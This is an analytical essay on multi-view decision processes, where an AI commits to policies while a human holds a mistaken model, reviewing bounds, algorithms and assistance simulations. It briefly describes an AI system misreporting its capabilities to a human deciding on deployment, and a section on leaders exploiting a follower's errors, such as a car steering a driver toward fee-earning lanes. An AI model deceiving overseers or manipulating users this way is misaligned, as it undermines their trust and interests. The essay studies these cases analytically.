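Lemma 4 limits the loss from naive play by the distance between the two models. Let m be the largest L1 distance between the players' next-state distributions, over all states and pairs of actions. In the copy of the paper hosted at Harvard, the bound is

joint optimum − naive value ≤ 2γm/(1 − γ)².

In the conference proceedings, Dimitrakakis and colleagues give the same bound without the γ in the numerator, which makes it slightly weaker. The figures below use the Harvard version.

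The bound holds because the two players' valuations of any pair of policies differ by at most Km. When the leader plays its naive policy x̄, the follower chooses a response ŷ that it values at least as highly as ȳ, its part of the joint optimum. The follower may undervalue ȳ and overvalue ŷ by at most Km each, so the true loss from playing ŷ instead of ȳ is at most 2Km.

At γ = 0.95, this bound exceeds the whole range of possible values once m reaches about 0.026 (0.025 in the proceedings version). For a single accident probability, this distance corresponds to an error of 1.3 percentage points, such as believing the probability is 2.3% when it is 1%. The lemma is informative for larger differences when the horizon is shorter. At γ = 0.5 it is informative up to a distance of 0.5, but at γ = 0.99 only up to about 0.005.

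The bound is large partly because small errors can cause large losses over a long horizon. Suppose a follower chooses between two machines, each of which earns 1 per step until it breaks. The first never breaks, and the second breaks with probability 2.6% per step. The follower believes that both break with probability 1.3% per step, and ties go against the leader, so it picks the second. At γ = 0.95, the first machine is worth 20 and the second about 13.4, so an error of 1.3 percentage points about each machine loses the pair a third of the available value. Lemma 4 allows a loss of 19.8 here, about three times the actual loss, or 9.9 if we count each shift of probability once.

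Corollary 1 bounds the loss from naive play using the distance between responses instead of the distance between models. The loss is at most K times the policy distance between ȳ and ŷ under μ₁. If the follower responds as the leader hoped, the bound is zero, however far apart the models are.

Corollary 1 is less useful when the follower's response does change. A follower that switches from one definite action to another changes its action probabilities by an L1 distance of 2. At γ = 0.95, the bound is then useless if the follower's actual influence in that state is more than about 0.026. In the machine example the influence is 0.052, so the corollary allows a loss of about 40 when at most 20 can be lost. Dimitrakakis and colleagues introduce the corollary as a refinement because the distance between models can be much larger than the distance between responses. But the distance between responses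 can also be the larger of the two, when a tiny difference in beliefs changes the choice of a nearly indifferent follower.

Corollary 2 applies the same bound to the loss to disagreement, because that loss can't be larger than the loss from naive play. Dimitrakakis and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that the best commitment is better than the naive policy. To show that, they need a lower bound.

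### A guaranteed gain from modelling the follower

Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the gain from modelling the follower. The leader works out how the follower will respond to the naive policy, finds a better reply to that response, and moves towards the reply as far as it can without changing the follower's response.

Suppose the engineer now sets the pump's pressure to high or low and the operator chooses petrol or diesel without seeing the setting. Each cell gives the engineer's probability that the pump will start, followed by the operator's:

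| | Petrol | Diesel |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0.7 |
| Low | 0, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.4 |

The joint optimum is high pressure and petrol. If a naive engineer commits to high pressure, the operator picks diesel and the pump doesn't start. The engineer's best reply to diesel is low pressure, but if the engineer commits to that, the operator switches to petrol and the pump still doesn't start. The engineer does better by randomizing, with probability w of using low pressure. The operator sticks with diesel as long as 0.7(1 − w) + 0.4w > 0.5(1 − w) + 0.8w, which simplifies to w < 1/3. The pump then starts with probability 0.6w, which is nearly 0.2 when w is just below 1/3.

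The general argument has the same steps. Let x̂ be the leader's best reply to ŷ. Let Δ be the most the leader could gain if the follower stuck to ŷ:

Δ = u₁(x̂, ŷ) − u₁(x̄, ŷ).

Let δ be the follower's preference gap, the amount by which it prefers ŷ to its next-best response when the leader plays x̄. Let d₁ and d₂ be the distances between x̄ and x̂ under the leader's and the follower's models.

Suppose the leader puts weight w on x̂ and 1 − w on x̄ in every state. By Lemma 3, this changes the follower's valuation of any response by at most wKd₂. In the worst case, the value of ŷ falls by that much and the value of another response rises by the same amount, so the follower still chooses ŷ as long as 2wKd₂ is less than δ. The leader can therefore raise w to about δ/(2Kd₂).

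The resulting policy is at distance (1 − w)d₁ from x̂, so it is worth at most (1 − w)Kd₁ less than x̂ would be against the same response. Substituting for w gives the theorem's lower bound on the gain:

Δ − Kd₁ + (δ/2)(d₁/d₂).

The formula needs a cap that Dimitrakakis and colleagues do not state, because w can't be greater than 1. If the follower thinks the leader has very little influence, d₂ is close to zero and the last term can be arbitrarily large. In that case the leader can play x̂ and gain Δ.

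A more serious problem is that the sum of the first two terms is never positive. Δ is the gain from moving from x̄ to x̂ against a fixed response, and Lemma 3 limits any such gain to Kd₁. The theorem's guarantee therefore comes entirely from the preference gap δ. With the version of Lemma 3 that counts each shift of probability once, Δ is at most a quarter of Kd₁, and the guarantee is positive only if w is more than 3/4. The theorem helps only when the follower prefers its response so strongly that the leader can already play something close to x̂.

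In the pump example, let γ be 0.95 and let the reward be 1 for one step if the pump starts. Then Δ is 0.57, Kd₁ is 1,520 and the last term is about 0.32. The theorem guarantees a gain of at least −1,519, but the mixture described above gains nearly 0.19. The bound is much lower because Lemma 3 allows for damage at every step of a long process, whereas this process ends after a single step.

The engineer can also do much better by changing the operator's response. If w is slightly more than 1/3, the operator switches to petrol, and the pump starts with probability close to 2/3. Dimitrakakis and colleagues introduce influence by asking how far the leader must move from its naive policy to make the follower play ȳ, as the operator does under this second mixture. Theorem 1 covers only cases where the follower keeps its mistaken response.

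Because of that restriction, the theorem does not apply to the lane example. When the driver overrides the car, the car's choice of lane has no effect, so the car has no better reply and Δ is zero. Yet modelling the driver gains 4.2, all of it from getting the driver to stop overriding.

The conference reviewers of the paper by Dimitrakakis and colleagues had similar doubts. One could not tell whether the bounds were tight or how anyone would apply them to a concrete case. Another found it hard to tell whether the bounds were non-trivial. The pump and lane examples largely support these doubts.

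### The driver's error and the point where it starts to matter

In the lane example, the pair's losses depend on whether the driver's error is large enough to change the driver's response. If the driver multiplies every accident probability by k instead of by five, the driver values the fast lane at 10 − 2k and overriding at 2.5 − 0.2k, and so accepts the fast lane as long as k is below about 4.17.

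| Error factor k | Model distance | Naive value | Stackelberg value | Loss to disagreement | Gain from modelling the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.2 | 0.064 | 2.3 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

The pair loses nothing from naive play when the driver believes that accidents are k = 4 times as common as they are. At k = 4.2, they lose 5.7, although the models are hardly any further apart. The argument behind Lemma 4, applied to this single choice, bounds the loss at 4(k − 1), which is 12 at k = 4 even though the true loss there is zero.

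The two gaps also move in opposite directions past the threshold. Just beyond it, the car can recover almost all the lost value by occasionally taking the middle lane. As the driver's error grows, the car has to give up more speed to keep the driver from overriding, and the Stackelberg value falls towards 3.8, the value of the slow lane. Modelling the driver is therefore most valuable when the driver's error is just large enough to cause an override.

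The direction of the error matters too. A driver who thinks accidents never happen is as far from the truth, in L1 distance, as one who thinks they are twice as likely as they are, and both accept the fast lane. The threshold depends on the effort of overriding. It would be about 3.3 if overriding took no effort, and 5 if the effort penalty were 3 instead of 1.5.

### When the leader can't reduce the loss

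Long before the multi-view decision process, control theorists had studied teams whose members share a goal but assign different probabilities. For quadratic costs, Basar gave sufficient conditions for an equilibrium to exist and be unique, both when the members decide as equals and when one leads. *Recursive algorithms for optimal solutions of stochastic teams* (1985) explains that new theory was needed because different agents may build incompatible models, a case that existing results on teams and games did not cover.

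A small quadratic problem shows that a leader may gain nothing from modelling the follower even when the loss from disagreement is large. Two bakers supply a market, and both want to minimise the same total cost. The leader bakes u, the follower bakes v and demand is D, all in hundreds of loaves. The cost is (D − u − v)² + u² + v². The leader correctly believes that D averages 3, while the follower believes that it averages 6.

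If the leader chose for both, each would bake 1, at an expected cost of 3. This and the costs below leave out a constant for the uncertainty in demand. When the leader commits to 1, the follower bakes 2.5 and the cost rises to 7.5. A leader that knows the follower's belief can predict v = (6 − u)/2, which makes the cost 1.5u² − 3u + 9. This is still lowest at u = 1, the naive choice, because the follower bakes 1.5 too much whatever the leader bakes, and the excess adds the same 4.5 to the cost. The leader can gain from modelling the follower only if its commitment changes how much the follower's error adds to the cost, as it does in the lane example.

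### Whether the follower should keep its model

A follower that sees the leader baking so little might infer that the leader knows something about demand, and would then revise its own estimate. The multi-view decision process rules this out by holding the follower's model fixed. Economists have long disagreed about whether such an assumption is reasonable.

Most of game theory assumes a common prior, meaning that players start with the same probabilities and later differ only because they receive different information. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if such players' current probabilities for an event are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), those probabilities must be equal.

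With a common prior, the driver could correct the mistake by reasoning about the car's choice. Suppose the driver's 5% for the fast lane is the average of two equally likely values, 1% and 9%, and the driver knows that the car can tell which is true. The car shares the driver's goal, so it would take the fast lane only if the probability were 1%. A driver who understood this would treat the car's choice as evidence of safety and let it drive. The loss of 1.5 therefore occurs only if the driver started with different beliefs, doubts the car's information, or doesn't reason about it.

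Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accept that people have personal utilities but not personal probabilities, when Savage's theory of expected utility derives both separately for each person. As Hanson (2006) describes the debate, one side argues that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs, and the other finds this unconvincing. Hanson himself argues that Bayesians who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. If a driver's fear of motorways comes from a known bias, Hanson's argument is a reason to change the driver's beliefs, but the fear still predicts the driver's behaviour just as well.

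*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* argues against the common objection that anything can happen once the common prior is dropped. Lemma 1 supports the objection when the players' models are unrestricted, because such models can reproduce any conflict of goals. Lemma 4 restricts the outcomes when the models are close enough, but over a long horizon they must be very close.

A leader's false belief about the follower creates a further difficulty. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) develops influence diagrams, which represent decisions as graphs, for players with inconsistent beliefs about the game and each other. In its example, an AI system has high capabilities with probability 10% and low capabilities otherwise. It reports either high or low capabilities to a human, who decides whether to deploy it. The human can see the true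 level and wants an honest system, but the system wrongly believes that the human sees only its report and wants a system with low capabilities.

The system therefore always reports low capabilities, and the human refuses to deploy it whenever the report is false. Foxabbott and colleagues point out that this outcome is not a Nash equilibrium in either player's model of the game. They argue that standard equilibria are often unrealistic for such players and propose working out best responses from the deepest level of belief upwards.

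Naive play in a Stackelberg game has the same structure, since the leader best-responds to an imagined follower, not the actual one. The follower sees the leader's committed policy and doesn't have to guess what the leader believes, so only the leader needs an accurate belief about the other player's model.

### Leaders who profit from the follower's error

If the leader and follower have different interests, the leader may want the follower to stay mistaken. Suppose a firm offers a contract to a worker whose project has a 50% chance of success. The worker thinks the chance is 80% and would accept any contract with an expected value of at least 8. A flat wage costs the firm 8. A bonus of 10, paid only on success, is worth 8 to the worker and costs the firm 5 on average. On average, the bonus therefore saves the firm 3 at the worker's expense.

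In 2011, Enrique de la Rosa analysed contracts with overconfident agents and distinguished overconfidence about success from overconfidence about the effect of one's own effort. The second kind reduces the bonus a worker needs to make an effort. If effort costs the worker 1 and raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, a worker with accurate beliefs needs a bonus of 10 for success, while one who thinks effort adds 20 points needs only 5. In de la Rosa's model, moderate overconfidence can therefore lead to weaker incentives and less risk for the agent, while strong overconfidence leads to contracts that expose the agent to more risk.

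Helping a follower and exploiting one require almost the same calculations. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Research Spotlight* describes how an AI system might steer a person by penalizing some actions or by changing how much influence the person thinks they have, and classifies this as an adversarial attack.

The lane example becomes a case of exploitation if the car's maker earns a fee for every trip in the fast lane. The mixture worth 6.5 uses the fast lane a quarter of the time. An even split between the fast and slow lanes doubles the maker's fees but lowers the true value to 5.9. Both mixtures are worth 1.5 in the driver's model, so the driver has no reason to object to the switch.

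## Algorithms for finding the best commitment, and simulations of their use

Whether a leader wants to help its follower or exploit it, it has to find the commitment that leads to the response it values most. A computer can do this quickly in a one-shot game, but the search is much harder in a game with many steps. The algorithm that Dimitrakakis and colleagues propose for multi-view decision processes uses an approximation, which can miss commitments worth making.

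### One linear programme for each response

A linear programme maximises a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. Computers can solve large ones quickly. In 2006, Conitzer and Sandholm showed that a leader with a single follower can find its best mixed commitment by solving one linear programme for each of the follower's actions. Each programme finds the commitment worth most to the leader among those to which that action is a best response. The leader then picks the best of these commitments.

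In the lane example, let *f*, *m* and *s* be the probabilities of the fast, middle and slow lanes. The programme for "accept" maximises the true value, 8*f* + 6*m* + 3.8*s*, subject to 2*m* + 3*s* ≥ 1.5, the condition for the driver to accept. The solution is *f* = 1/4 and *m* = 3/4, which is worth 6.5. If the driver overrides, the car gets 2.3 whatever it does, so it chooses the first solution.

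The leader's model appears only in the sum to be maximised, and the follower's model only in the constraints, so a disagreement about facts makes the calculation no harder than a disagreement about goals. The best mixture uses only two of the three lanes because a linear programme always has a solution at a corner of the permitted region, where the leader uses at most as many actions as the follower has.

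The programme counts a tie as acceptance, so its solution may be out of reach if ties go against the leader.

*Commitment to Correlated Strategies* shows that the separate programmes can be merged into one. By contrast, finding a player's best Nash equilibrium is NP-hard even with two players. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in the problem's size, and most computer scientists think none exists.

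The leader's problem also becomes NP-hard if it faces two followers at once, or one follower who could be of several types. If the driver could be any of ten types, each of whom may accept or override, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of responses, and the simple method needs a programme for each.

In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) let the leader promise payments as well as a strategy. They find that the best combination is easy to compute in some cases and NP-hard in others.

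Payments can be especially cheap when the players' models differ. Suppose the car's maker promises the driver slightly more than 30 if there is an accident in the fast lane. The driver puts the chance of an accident at 5%, so he values the promise at just over 1.5, which is enough for him to accept the fast lane. The maker expects to pay only about 0.3. The trip itself is then worth 8, the joint optimum, because the maker and the driver are in effect betting on an accident whose probability they disagree about.

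### Why many steps make the problem hard

An ordinary Markov decision process also has an enormous number of policies, but it is easy to solve. The best action in a state doesn't depend on how the player got there, so a computer can start at the last step and work backwards. This method doesn't work with a leader and a follower, because what the leader will do later affects what the follower does now.

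Suppose a motorway has two entrances. At each one, the driver either hands over to the car for the rest of the trip or drives by hand in the slow lane. At the north entrance, driving by hand takes an effort of 1.5, as before. At the south entrance it takes 3.5, so the driver values driving by hand at −0.5 and would hand over even to a car that always takes the fast lane.

The car should therefore take the fast lane on trips from the south, which gives 8, and use the mixture on trips from the north, which gives 6.5. If half the trips start at each entrance, the average is 7.25. A policy that depends only on the current state must treat all cars on the motorway alike. Its best option is to use the mixture for everyone, which gives 6.5, since always taking the fast lane would average only 5.15.

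Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove more generally (Theorem 2) that a multi-view decision process may not have a dominating policy that depends only on the current state, whereas an ordinary decision process always does. A dominating policy is at least as good as every other policy from every starting state. In their counterexample, the best policy depends on which states the players have already visited.

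A car that can't randomise faces a hard problem even if the driver makes only one decision. Suppose a trip has many stretches, the car picks the fast or middle lane for each, and the driver decides at the start whether to hand over control. The car has to give up the fast lane on enough stretches for the driver to accept, while losing as little true value as possible. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. The problem is easier for a car that can randomise, since it can give up the fast lane on the stretches where the driver's fear is greatest relative to the true loss, and then randomise between lanes on one more.

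Randomising helps less when the follower makes many decisions that depend on the same commitments. The leader then has to choose which decisions to influence, much as it does when the follower could be one of many types. Dimitrakakis and colleagues rely on a 2012 proof by Letchford and co-authors that finding optimal commitments in stochastic games is NP-hard.

In principle, the leader can still use the usual method by enlarging the state. Dimitrakakis and colleagues define this larger state, the hyper-state, as the current state plus everything the leader has committed to do from now on. The follower's choice depends on nothing else, so the game is Markov again. But there are far too many hyper-states to list. With only five states, three lanes and ten steps to go, there are 3⁵⁰ deterministic commitments, or about 7 × 10²³, and infinitely many mixed ones.

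### The backward-induction algorithm

To get around this, Dimitrakakis and colleagues give up on the exact optimum and work backwards through the ordinary states. The algorithm starts at the last step and does the following for each state:

1. Calculate the value of each pair of actions to each player, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The leader's value uses μ₁ and the follower's uses μ₂.
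2. For each follower action, solve a linear programme to find the leader's best mixture among those to which that action is a best response.
3. Keep the best of these mixtures, and record the value of the resulting choices to each player.

The algorithm then moves one step earlier and repeats the procedure with the recorded values. (The Harvard copy of the paper prints μ₁ for both players in step 1. This seems to be a misprint, since each player has its own model in another copy.) With 100 steps, 20 states and four follower actions, the algorithm solves only 8,000 small linear programmes.

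A deterministic version searches over the leader's single actions instead of solving a linear programme. Because the policy can keep changing from step to step, Dimitrakakis and colleagues also extract a stationary policy by testing the policies from individual steps and keeping the best.

The main weakness appears in a two-step version of the lane example. The driver first decides whether to hand over for the whole trip, and the car then picks a lane. The algorithm starts with the second step. The driver has nothing left to decide by then, so the car takes the fast lane, which has a true value of 8 but is worth 0 to the driver. At the first step, the driver compares this 0 with 1.5 for driving by hand and refuses to hand over. The result is 2.3, the same as under naive play, even though the algorithm had the driver's exact model.

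A binding promise to take the middle lane would yield 6, and one to use the best mixture would yield nearly 6.5. The algorithm finds neither because, once the driver has handed over, the car would gain by breaking its promise. Dimitrakakis and colleagues describe the computed policies as subgame perfect, meaning that they are optimal from every point onwards given how the follower will respond. That is the right standard for a leader that can bind itself only one step at a time, but a leader that can bind itself for the whole trip can do better.

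Economists who study long-term contracts keep track of such promises by adding to the state the value that the leader has promised the follower, calculated with the follower's model. In the two-step example, the car would consider arriving at the second step with a promise of 1.5 and find the best lane mixture that honours it, which gives 6.5. This single number is much easier to handle than a whole future policy, although a computer has to approximate its continuous range with a grid.

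The algorithm's linear programmes also assume that an indifferent follower does what the leader wants, whereas the paper's definition of the Stackelberg value assumes the opposite. A small safety margin would fix this inconsistency.

One conference reviewer of the paper by Dimitrakakis and colleagues also objected that the method is approximate, with no bound on how far its solution falls short of the best one, and that discrete states and actions are very different from real driving. The two-step example supports the first objection, since the algorithm gains nothing there over naive play.

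Another reviewer pointed out that the cited work on backward induction deals with zero-sum games. In other games, a subgame can have several equilibria with different values, so it isn't clear which value to pass back to the previous step. Commitment removes much of this ambiguity because the leader chooses first, but some remains. If two lanes have the same true value and the driver fears only one of them, nothing in the algorithm favors the lane the driver doesn't fear at the last step, although the choice may determine whether the driver hands over at an earlier step.

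The same reviewer asked how a deterministic policy could be approximately optimal when the players' different views may make mixing necessary. In the lane example, the best deterministic commitment is worth 6, compared with 6.5 for the best mixed one. This loss is modest, but the classical theorems show that it can be much larger in other games.

### The highway and the food-and-shelter grid

Dimitrakakis and colleagues tested the algorithm on intervention games, in which an AI controls a process and a human can override it. Any single-player decision process can become an intervention game. The human gets the same actions as the AI, plus a null action that leaves the AI's choice in place, and incurs a penalty for any action except the null action.

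In the first simulation, a car travels down a highway with several lanes, and the faster lanes carry a higher risk of an accident. The human overestimates the accident probabilities by some factor. The second simulation adapts an existing test problem to a grid of five by five cells. The player looks for food, which appears in one of the top five locations, and has to maintain a shelter that may otherwise collapse. The human overestimates the relevant probabilities and thinks diagonal moves go wrong more often than they do. Both simulations ran for 100 steps with γ = 0.95 and compared six conditions:

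| Condition | The AI | The human |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Has the correct model | Has the correct model |
| Mixed | Knows the human's model and may randomise | Responds by a wrong model |
| Pure | Knows the human's model and never randomises | Responds by a wrong model |
| Stationary | Repeats the best of the first 25 single-step policies from Pure | Responds by a wrong model |
| Naive | Assumes that the human has the correct model | Responds by a wrong model |
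| Human | Adopts the human's wrong model | Agrees with the AI |

The three conditions in which the AI planned around the human's model did considerably better than the naive and human conditions. Mixed did slightly better than the other two, so the AI could get most of the benefit without randomising. Pure and Stationary performed similarly, which suggests that the algorithm usually settled on a stable policy despite Theorem 2.

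When the penalty for overriding was small, the naive AI did worse than an AI that adopted the human's mistaken model, because the human accepted the penalty and overrode the naive AI, as in the lane example.

As the cost of overriding rose, every condition except Human moved closer to the joint optimum, because the human overrode less often. The highway results are weaker evidence for this than the grid results, because the highway's cost parameter also changed the cost of driving slowly.

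Dimitrakakis and colleagues present these results as curves, so the gains are hard to state exactly. The human's errors were also large. When they varied the cost on the highway, they had the human overestimate accident probabilities by a factor of 25, compared with a factor of five in the lane example.

The AI knew the human's model exactly, and an exact Stackelberg policy can never do worse than the naive policy, so the direction of the main result was close to guaranteed. The simulations are still informative because the approximate algorithm achieved a large gain in these two settings, which the two-step example shows is not guaranteed. In *Multi-view Sequential Games*, Dimitrakakis and colleagues report that a helper was useful in simulation even when its beliefs about the human's model were inaccurate.

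### Assistants that have to infer the user's model

A working assistant would have to watch its user to learn how they think. Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them*, tested this with walkers on a seven-by-seven grid that has four possible goals and an L-shaped wall. Each walker heads for the same goal on every trip. The assistant decides once per trip whether to take a small penalty to open a shortcut through the wall.

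A helper that saw only the current layout could still learn some sensible rules, such as opening the wall when all four goals were on the far side. Other helpers also watched the first four steps of four earlier trips by the same walker. They learned to group walkers by goal, which raised the average return from −4.82 to −4.66. The average rose to −4.59 if the helper had practised predicting walkers' actions or goals beforehand. The best possible return was −4.47.

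The walkers differ in their goals but not in their beliefs, and they don't know that the helper exists. The experiment therefore measures the value of predicting a follower when the leader makes no commitment.

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) is closer to the problem of differing models. Its assistant only gives advice, which the simulated user can reject, and must infer both what the user wants and how the user's thinking is biased.

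In one task, the user decides how much of three products to make over 50 steps. Much like the second baker in the earlier example, the user has a wrong model of demand. Demand is random, but the user plans as if it were a single number, which may be too high or too low. In 20 runs, users without help averaged a reward of 123.7. An assistant that assumed the user had no bias raised this to 175.5, and one that inferred the bias raised it to 185.5. Full automation with the user's true reward function got 187.6.

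De Peuter and Kaski describe the advantage of 10 between the two assistants' averages as small, but found it significant when they compared the results run by run. They could compare them this way because each run applied every method to the same problem. The difference would look unreliable from the standard errors of the averages alone, which are between 8 and 10.

| Simulation | No help | Help without a model of this user | Help with an inferred model | Benchmark |
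|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keurulainen and colleagues, grid | −5.85 | −4.82 | −4.59 | −4.47 |
| De Peuter and Kaski, inventory | 123.7 | 175.5 | 185.5 | 187.6 |

Help without a model of the particular user achieved about 75% of the possible improvement on the grid and about 81% in the inventory task. Inferring the model added about another sixth in both. On the highway, though, naive help could be worse than copying the human's mistakes. This is probably because users can ignore bad advice with almost no effort but have to work to override a car, so modelling the follower matters most where unwanted help is hard to refuse.

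De Peuter and Kaski's second task was planning a day trip from 100 points of interest. About half of the simulated users had an anchoring bias, meaning they would not consider adding any place more than 500 metres from their current route. In 75 runs, an assistant that inferred whether the user had this bias did significantly better after 11 interactions than both an assistant that assumed no users had it and one that assumed all users did. The planning took about ten hours of processor time per run.

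### Users who respond imperfectly

De Peuter and Kaski's users best-respond only approximately. They pick an action of their own, then switch to the assistant's suggestion with a probability that depends on how much better it looks to them. The probability is 50% when the two look equally good and approaches 100% as the suggestion's perceived advantage grows.

A rule like this changes the best commitment in the lane example. Suppose the driver's odds of accepting are *e* to the power 10*d*, where *d* is the driver's value for accepting minus the value for overriding. At the theoretical optimum, a 25% chance of the fast lane, the driver is indifferent and overrides half the time, so the trip is worth only 4.4. The car does best with about a 7% chance of the fast lane, which is worth about 6.04. The middle lane alone is worth 5.98, so randomising adds only about 0.06.

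*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) uses a simpler rule, in which the user accepts each suggestion with probability α and otherwise follows a fixed habit. The paper gives an example in which perfect advice does harm. At the first fork, left gives a certain reward of 0.5 and right leads to a second fork, where right gives 1 and left gives −1. Without advice, the user goes left at the first fork and would choose at random at the second.

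An assistant that recommends the best actions recommends "right" both times. The user then averages (1 − α)/2 + α², which is below 0.5 whenever α is between 0 and 1/2 (about 0.44 at α = 1/4). The advice leads the user to a place where they need more advice but will probably ignore it. An assistant that accounted for this would recommend the safe path.

Finding the best suggestions for such a user is easy because the user's habits don't depend on what the assistant plans to suggest later. The assistant therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which each suggestion has some chance of being ignored. The motorway example was difficult because the driver looks ahead to the car's later choices. Dieckow and Murena's model avoids that difficulty, but it can't represent a driver who refuses to hand over for fear of what the car will do next.

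In their grid-world simulations, some landmarks attract the user and others repel it. Across 20 random sets of preferences, an assistant that knew the user's habits achieved higher and less variable returns than one that recommended the best actions, particularly when α was low. An assistant that had to infer the habits also outperformed the one that recommended the best actions when α was 0.3 or less, and matched the one that knew the habits. In another test, the user became less willing to accept suggestions over time, and the assistant learned to save them for the states where they mattered most.

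In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) model users whose beliefs are wrong because they forget. The user walks through a T-shaped maze, looks at an object in a side room and has to turn towards the matching object at the end. At each step, the user may forget what it saw. A moderately forgetful user spends longer looking at the object, a more forgetful one goes back to check, and one with no memory skips the room and guesses.

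The assistant inferred the rate of forgetting, which ranges from 0 to 1, from the user's movements. After 100 steps, its average error was below 0.01. It could then remind the user of the object for a small penalty or recommend a move for a larger one. It mostly did not intervene with users who had good memories, reminded moderately forgetful users, and recommended moves to those who would immediately forget a reminder.

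Unlike steering, reminding corrects the user's belief instead of working around it. Zhu and colleagues report no comparison with an assistant that lacks the user model, so their results don't show how much the model helps.

### Followers built on the assistant's own assumptions

In most of these simulations, the follower and the assistant's model of the follower come from the same equations. Zhu and colleagues draw the user's rate of forgetting from eleven possible values, and the assistant starts with the same eleven values. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant detects the anchoring bias with 95% accuracy after two interactions, but it only has to decide whether the user follows the 500-metre rule. De Peuter and Kaski say that they did not test an assistant with the wrong kind of user model, and that a perfect model of a person is unlikely.

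Dieckow and Murena tested one such mismatch, a user who acts at random. Their assistant did about as well as one that only recommended the best actions, so the wrong model did little harm, but personalising no longer helped.

The follower on the simulated highway also knows the AI's full policy, and its beliefs about accidents stay fixed however many trips are safe, whereas a real driver's might change. The cost of overriding is another assumption. It determines whether naive play beats copying the human, and only experiments with people can measure it.

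The designers of a simulation also decide in advance which of the user's choices are mistakes. A tourist who won't consider a museum 600 metres away may be anchored to the current route or may dislike walking. De Peuter and Kaski's simulation treats the refusal as a bias, so when a version of their assistant that can change the plan itself adds the museum anyway, this counts as an improvement. They cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observing behaviour isn't always enough to tell biases from preferences. With a real tourist, the assistant could make the day worse by adding the museum and not detect the error.

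## Theorems on a leader that is wrong about the follower

The AI on the simulated highway knew the human's model exactly, but an assistant in real use has only an estimate. Even a small error in that estimate can cause a large loss, because the leader's best commitment often leaves the follower close to switching to a different response.

### Fragility at the point of indifference

In the lane example, the car assumes that the driver multiplies accident probabilities by five, so its best commitment is to take the fast lane a quarter of the time. If the true factor is 5.1, the driver values accepting the mixture at 1.375 and overriding it at 1.48. The driver therefore overrides, and the value of the trip falls from 6.5 to 2.3. An error of about 2% in the car's estimate of the factor leaves it no better off than a car with no model of the driver.

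An error in the other direction does little harm. If the factor is 4.8, the driver still accepts and the pair still gets 6.5. The car could have used the fast lane up to 37% of the time, which would have given 6.7, so the loss is about 0.2.

The middle lane alone is worth 6 and is much safer, because the driver accepts it up to a factor of about 5.6. The quarter mixture gains 0.5 over this if the driver accepts it and loses 3.7 if the driver overrides it, so it is worth trying only if the car assigns at least 88% probability to the factor being no higher than 5. If every factor between 4.5 and 5.5 is equally likely, the quarter mixture averages 4.4. A mixture with only 4% fast lane is a reasonable compromise, since all of these drivers accept it and it yields 6.08.

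The fragility comes from the jump in the driver's response. In the two-bakers example, the follower's output changes gradually with its belief about demand, and the leader's best commitment is to bake 100 loaves whatever the follower believes. *Solving Strongly Convex and Smooth Stackelberg Games Without Modeling the Follower* (2023) studies games with gradual responses like this, in which costs are bowl-shaped and have no kinks. The leader does not know the follower's costs or how the follower learns, and relies on observed responses, which only need to be close to the follower's best ones.

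### Commitments with a safety margin

Gan and colleagues propose a way to guard against the jump. They call a response δ-optimal if the follower's payoff from it is less than δ below the payoff from its best response. In a *robust* Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses the commitment that maximizes its own payoff, assuming the follower picks the δ-optimal response that is worst for the leader.

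The definition covers cases where the follower misjudges the commitment or makes a mistake, and cases where the leader misjudges the follower's payoffs. If each of the leader's estimates of those payoffs is off by at most ε, then by those estimates the follower's actual choice is at most 2ε worse than the best one. The leader can therefore allow for errors in its estimates by choosing δ slightly above 2ε.

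For the car, insurance first means less of the fast lane and then some of the slow lane:

| Margin δ, in the driver's payoff | Best robust commitment | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 25% fast, 75% middle | 6.5 |
| 0.1 | 20% fast, 80% middle | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | Middle | 6 |
| 1 | 50% middle, 50% slow | 4.9 |
| 1.5 | Slow | 3.8 |
| Above 1.5 | None that rules out an override | 2.3 |

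The guaranteed value falls gradually until δ reaches 1.5 and then drops at once to 2.3. Gan and colleagues can rule out such drops up to a point they call the inducibility gap, Δ. It is the largest number such that, for every response, the leader has some commitment that makes that response better for the follower than any other by at least Δ. In the lane example, committing to the slow lane makes accepting better by 1.5, and committing to the fast lane makes overriding better by 1.5, so Δ is 1.5.

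Their main theorem applies to games with all payoffs between 0 and 1. If δ is less than Δ, the leader's robust value is at least its Stackelberg value minus δ/Δ.

The proof mixes two commitments. The first is the leader's ordinary best commitment, to which the desired response is a best response, though perhaps by little or no margin. The second is a safer commitment, under which the desired response is better for the follower than any other by at least Δ. The leader puts weight δ/Δ on the safer commitment and the rest on the ordinary one. The desired response is then better than any other by at least δ, so the follower has no other δ-optimal response. The leader loses at most δ/Δ, because at worst the safer commitment earns it nothing.

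When we rescale the bound to the car's payoffs, it allows a loss of up to 0.38 at δ = 0.1. The actual loss is 0.1, so the bound is far tighter here than the bounds for multi-view decision processes.

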